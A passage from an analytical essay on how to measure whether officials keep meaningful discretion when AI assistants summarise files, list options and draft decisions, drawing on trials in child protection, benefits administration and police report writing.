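The AI Act gives the same result in both columns because classification depends on the intended use, not one official's habits. The UK test is the most sensitive to what the official does, but it may also be the hardest to enforce. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. A regulator would also need to know what the official had read, which a signature doesn't record. The ICO wants organisations to keep records of how people were involved, and a log of which pages an official opened would provide part of that record.

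Control that people exercise before a case arrives counts for little under the UK test. According to the ICO, designing a system isn't meaningful involvement, because it happens too early to change a particular result, and neither is entering the data if the system then decides. An agency might have its best caseworkers write careful instructions for an assistant and let junior staff approve the results unread. Under the ICO's draft, its decisions would lack meaningful human involvement, even if they were better than before and experienced people had greatly influenced them.

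## How can discretion be measured without a single decision point?

The override rate is little help to a regulator who wants to know whether people are meaningfully involved in decisions when an assistant summarises and drafts but recommends nothing. Researchers can still randomly vary what the assistant does and measure how much decisions change. Logs and early drafts can add detail if somebody keeps them. No single figure replaces the override rate, and most of these methods measure the assistant's influence better than they measure the person's discretion.

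### Why the standard measures fail

To measure an override, researchers need a record of what was recommended, what was chosen, who made the choice, and when. The recommendation and the choice must be in the same terms. Researchers must also compare the choice with what the person would have done unaided.

The child-protection screener still makes a dated choice, under her own name, to open a case or close a report. Researchers can use that choice as the outcome of a trial even if earlier steps had mostly settled it.

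When an AI assistant shapes the whole workflow, there is usually no longer a recommendation to compare with the screener's decision. A summary of a family's file doesn't include a recommendation on whether to investigate, so her choice can't agree or disagree with it. A draft rationale does contain a decision, but if she asked for the draft after making up her mind, it will nearly always match her choice.

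How much is recorded depends on the software. An assistant can delete a draft as soon as the user closes the window, or it can log every prompt and reply, which is far more information than a court has about how a judge read a printout.

The comparison is harder because an assistant gives no advice until somebody asks. Researchers could run a standard prompt on the unassisted cases afterwards, but they wouldn't know whether the screener would have asked that question.

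Weight on advice has a similar problem, because the formula requires a first estimate and a single piece of advice. Suppose the screener reads an assistant's summary that puts the risk to the hungry boy at 60 out of 100, and then gives her own estimate of 45. The weight is 0.25 if she would have said 40 unaided, 0.5 if she would have said 30, and 0 if she would have said 45. Nobody can tell which weight is right, because she saw the summary before forming her own estimate.

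A recorded first estimate isn't enough to measure discretion if the advice changes. Say a user writes down 40, the assistant suggests 60, she objects, the assistant lowers its suggestion to 50, and she settles on 48. The weight she gave the advice is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4 if the advice was 60, and 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 if it was 50. If the assistant never gives a number, the weight can't be calculated.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe the same difficulty for choices between two options. An assistant may argue for both options, or recommend one with a mixture of good and bad reasons. If someone accepts its argument but rejects its recommendation, it is unclear whether they relied on it. Agreement rates and switch fractions also require a known correct answer and advice that people accept or reject as a whole, but someone might trust a paragraph's topic and doubt one of its facts. The few studies of reliance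 on language models that use these older measures mostly avoid this by asking people whether factual statements are true.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much people edit an assistant's text, how its influence builds up over a conversation, and whether people check its sources. They also propose judging reliance by its results, so relying on the assistant and not getting the desired outcome might count as overreliance. This last proposal seems wrong as it stands, because a sensible decision can turn out badly. If a screener closes 100 reports based on accurate summaries and two of the children later come to harm, she didn't necessarily rely too much on the summaries in those two cases. Showing that she did would also require evidence that she would have done better without them.

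Overreliance also differs from lost discretion. A screener who signs a hundred correct drafts without reading them makes no mistakes, but she hasn't used her discretion.

### Where the older designs still work

These problems mostly disappear when an assistant answers a fixed question. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot suggestions on 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions on food stamp rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Of these caseworkers, 31 had no suggestions and 94 saw one beside every question. The researchers had prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance, so they could vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100% between caseworkers.

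This trial meets all four conditions. It also has something the bail studies lacked, since experts had verified the correct answers.

Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly on their own and 70% with chatbot suggestions. Despite this overall gain, they did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. On 35 mostly difficult questions that some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers got 38% right, compared with 73% for those who saw a right suggestion and 18.5% for those who saw a wrong one.

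The responsiveness model from the bail example gives an estimate of how well caseworkers told right suggestions from wrong ones. When the suggestion was right, 0.73 = r + (1 − r) × 0.38, so caseworkers deferred about 56% of the time. When it was wrong, they could be right only if they didn't defer and would have been right anyway, so 0.185 = (1 − r) × 0.38, and they deferred about 51% of the time. On this simple model, caseworkers deferred to bad advice almost as often as to good advice. That fits the trial's finding that caseworkers' ratings of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy.

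An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots. But every disagreement with a perfect chatbot was a mistake, while many disagreements with a poor one were correct. Even with a perfect chatbot, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right.

The trial is less informative about ordinary use. The caseworkers wrote no prompts, and about 37% of them failed an attention check. The real chatbot that inspired the study answered 85% of a sample of multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when the same questions were open-ended. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues also report a 14-week pilot of that chatbot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used it, submitting an average of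 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. The headline claim that the chatbot improves accuracy by 40% appears to come from the trial's prepared suggestions, since 70% is about 40% higher than 49%. It is probably weak evidence about the chatbot's effect on people who asked it about one question a week.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a more open task in Colorado, where adjudicators decide whether people who have lost or left a job qualify for unemployment benefits. If the worker's and the employer's accounts conflict, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. An AI tool suggests topics, the adjudicator picks some and can add instructions, and the tool then drafts the questions.

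Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. The researchers chose at random who started with the tool, and assigned each claim to two people with it and two without. Quality reviewers then compared the resulting questions in pairs without knowing which had been produced with the tool.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but reviewers saw no clear difference in average quality, and the average time fell by only four seconds. Reviewers preferred the tool's unedited questions to the ones the agency had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and the originals in 31%. But they also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, had more time, or taken more care because they were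 in a trial. Without this control group, an agency that compared the tool with its past work would probably have bought it.

Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the questions those two wrote with it. The tool may therefore help weaker adjudicators catch up, but two people are too few to rely on.

The design worked because the task had a clear beginning and end, and several people could do it for the same claim. But it measured the quality of questions that nobody sent, so it can't show whether the tool would have changed who received benefits.

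### Varying what the assistant does

For work with no such boundaries, an agency could choose at random which referrals get the assistant. Comparing decisions on referrals with and without it would show its whole effect, but not which part of its work mattered. The comparison would also measure the effect of access, which may be smaller than the effect of use. If access raised the share of referrals accepted by 6 percentage points and 65% of screeners used the assistant, the effect among users would be about 6 ÷ 0.65 = 9 points, assuming access changed nothing for the others.

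The agency could find out which part mattered by switching the assistant on at separate stages. Suppose a hotline runs a trial with five groups of referrals and gets these results.

| What the assistant does | Referrals accepted | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | – |
| Summaries only | 46% | +6 |
| Option lists only | 43% | +3 |
| Drafts only | 41% | +1 |
| All three | 55% | +15 |

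The separate effects add up to 10 points, but the three features together have an effect of 15. The other 5 points come from interactions, in which one part of the assistant's work changes the effect of another. For example, a summary that emphasizes neglect might lead the assistant to put an investigation at the top of its list, and a fluent draft might then settle the screener's remaining doubts. A supplier that tested each feature separately would miss a third of the total effect.

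Suppose also that workers reject only 4% of the final drafts. In 1,000 referrals they would reject 40 drafts, while the assistant would have produced a net increase of 150 accepted referrals. The rejection rate could be the same if the assistant had only written up what people had already decided, so readers can't infer the 15 points, the 5 points or the importance of the summaries from it.

Comparing the five groups can't show which parts interact, so the hotline would also need to test the parts in pairs. Suppose screeners accept 53% of referrals with summaries and lists, 48% with summaries and drafts, and 44% with lists and drafts. Summaries and lists together add 13 points, 4 more than the 9 predicted from their separate effects, so that pair accounts for 4 of the 5 extra points. Summaries and drafts account for the remaining point.

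These extra groups also show that the summaries don't account for a fixed share of the result. Summaries alone raise acceptance by 6 points, but adding them to lists and drafts raises it by 11 points, from 44% to 55%. A manager deciding whether to switch off only the summaries needs the 11-point figure.

Measuring interactions also requires a large sample. With 1,000 referrals in each of the original five groups, the standard error would be about 2.2 points for the total effect and 4.4 for the interactions, because the interaction estimate combines the uncertainty of all five groups. Reducing the interaction error to 2.5 points would take about 3,100 referrals per group. A hotline that receives 1,000 referrals a month would need more than 15 months to collect them.

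Even a precise result wouldn't show whether people had lost discretion. Screeners might accept more referrals because the summaries mention earlier reports they would otherwise have missed. The assistant would then have helped them use their discretion well.

Randomising the assistant's stance is a more direct test. Researchers could write two accurate summaries of the same file, one stressing the dangers to the child and the other the family's strengths, and randomly choose which one each screener sees. If screeners form their own view from the file, the choice of summary should make little difference. If they accept 52% of referrals with the first summary and 44% with the second, the emphasis alone has changed at least 8% of decisions. This method doesn't require anyone to record a first opinion. The autocomplete experiments used biased assistants in a similar way.

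Comparing two versions of a summary can't detect an influence that both share. If neither mentions the boy's grandmother, the comparison will miss the effect of leaving her out. Researchers could test for that by removing one important fact from some summaries and counting how often screeners find it in the file. This is perhaps the most direct test of whether someone has an independent basis for disagreeing with the assistant. An agency couldn't do this with real children at risk, so it would have to use closed cases. Screeners may read those more carefully because they know they are in a study, or less carefully because nothing depends on the answer.

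### Recording what the person does

An agency could instead ask the screener for a provisional decision and a list of the responses she is considering before she sees the assistant's work. If she writes "talk to the grandmother" and the assistant's list omits it, researchers can see whether she still considers it afterward. The provisional decision also gives them the first estimate they need to calculate weight on advice.

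The drawback is that she must read the file first, which removes much of the reason for having a summary. Researchers could check whether writing down a view also makes her more reluctant to change it by asking her to do so in a random half of cases and comparing her final decisions with those in the other half. They would still miss anything that influenced her before she wrote down her view, such as an intake form the assistant had filled in.

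Tracing edits takes less of her time. In the Colorado trial, adjudicators used 22% of the AI drafts unchanged and discarded only 1%, and reviewers preferred the edited versions to the tool's drafts. Magesh and colleagues conclude that people showed little sign of relying on the tool too much or too little. The edits are good evidence that people read the drafts and improved them. But an adjudicator could reword every question and still ask only about the topics the tool suggested, and participants did regularly use those topics. The trial's data could help to distinguish rewording questions from choosing what to ask about, because two people wrote questions for each claim without the tool. Researchers could count how many of the tool's topics those people also raised.

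The amount of text changed is a poor measure of how much an edit matters. Reordering the paragraphs changes much of the page but may not affect the meaning, while deleting "not" from "the mother was not at home" could decide a case.

The amount of editing becomes a worse guide to discretion if managers set a quota for it. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), police agencies can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in an AI draft before they submit it, and moving words counts as changing them. Agencies can also have the software insert obvious errors that officers must remove, such as a reference to a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Removing such an error shows that an officer has looked at the page, but the officer might still miss a statement attributed to the wrong witness.

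Attributing decisions from logs, as Anthropic did for coding sessions, covers more of the work than tracking edits does. It can show who first mentioned an option and who settled it, but not what the person would have done otherwise. As in those sessions, it can also miss unspoken assumptions and the influence of a list the assistant wrote.

Researchers could test the method in a trial by switching option lists on at random and checking whether the share of decisions attributed to screeners changes. If the lists clearly alter what screeners choose but the attributed share stays at 70%, the method is missing an important part of the assistant's influence.

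### Why early drafts matter

Edit tracing and attribution both depend on records that an agency or supplier may have reason not to keep. EFF quotes an Axon product manager saying the company didn't store Draft One's original drafts "by design", to spare police and prosecutors "disclosure headaches". Without the original draft, nobody can tell which words came from the software. EFF points out that an officer whose testimony contradicts a report could blame the AI, and that this would be hard to disprove.

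Axon (2025) told agencies in an optional programme that a language model would compare Draft One's text with the final reports. Axon could therefore learn how much officers edited the drafts, but courts and outside researchers could not.

California has since required police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. *Penal Code section 13663*, which became law in October 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025), also requires them to record who used the AI and which footage the software drew on, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct.

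Axon responded with a setting, off by default, that keeps original drafts. With the first draft and the signed report, a defence lawyer can see what the officer added, removed or left alone. The setting doesn't save the versions in between, so the lawyer can't tell whether the officer corrected a mistake immediately or only after a supervisor objected.

Officers can also contribute before the first draft by typing or dictating details for Draft One to include. The software records that they did so, but not what they said. A sentence in the AI's draft may therefore be the officer's own account in different words. Someone comparing the two documents would credit it to the software and underestimate the officer's contribution.

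Agencies can block Draft One for certain types of incident, and the audit trail records when an officer is refused a draft, changes the incident type and tries again. Like the Allegheny County screeners' choice of allegations, this change happens before there is any output to accept or reject.

California's rule covers only police reports. A child-protection agency that wanted to study its own assistant would need to keep the prompts and standing instructions, the model version, every output the screener saw, and the final text. It would also need to limit access to these logs. Allegheny's workers sometimes agreed with the score to avoid criticism, and screeners who expect managers to count their edits may start making edits to satisfy them.

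### Colleagues who talk and models that change

Random assignment works only if the two groups continue to differ in their exposure to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about spillovers within teams and about people in the control group who use AI without permission. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, notes that control participants may come across AI in an ordinary search engine or use it after hours.

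Suppose the hotline's assistant raises acceptance from 40% to 55%, but screeners without it discuss cases with colleagues who have it, which raises their own acceptance by a third as much. They would accept 45% of referrals, and the measured effect would be 10 percentage points instead of the true 15.

The hotline could avoid this by assigning whole offices, but that makes a trial much less precise, because decisions within an office tend to be similar. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per office and ρ is the share of variation between offices. With 1,000 referrals per office and a ρ of only 0.01, the divisor is about 11, so each office provides as much information as about 91 independent referrals.

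Spillovers can also happen within one person. A Colorado adjudicator who learned from the tool to ask about workplace safety could ask about it unaided the following week. This would shrink the measured difference, and may partly explain why the trial found so little.

Some people won't work without AI. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, started a new experiment on software developers' productivity in August 2025 but concluded that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably made the measured speed-up too small. An agency can require its staff to take part, but it can't easily prevent resentment.

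The assistant may also change during a trial. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, the result will be the average effect of two versions, and the older one may no longer be available. The trial guidelines recommend using the same version throughout. Colorado could do this easily because it ran an openly available model inside its own computing environment. However, that model was small and is now old, so a current one might do better. Gosciak and colleagues reduced their dependence on any one model by varying the chatbot's accuracy directly. An agency can use their results to estimate the effect of a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, whichever company makes it.

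An agency that can't keep the assistant on one version could permanently leave a small random share of cases unassisted. If the hotline did this with 5% of its 1,000 monthly referrals, the standard error of the assistant's effect would be about 7 points after one month and 2 points after a year. The agency could confirm a 15-point effect over the year, but it couldn't tell within a month that an update had changed the effect by 3 points.

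The unassisted group would also change. After several years, many of the screeners handling those cases would have little practice reading a whole file. The comparison would then measure the effect of removing the assistant, which may be quite different from the effect of introducing it.
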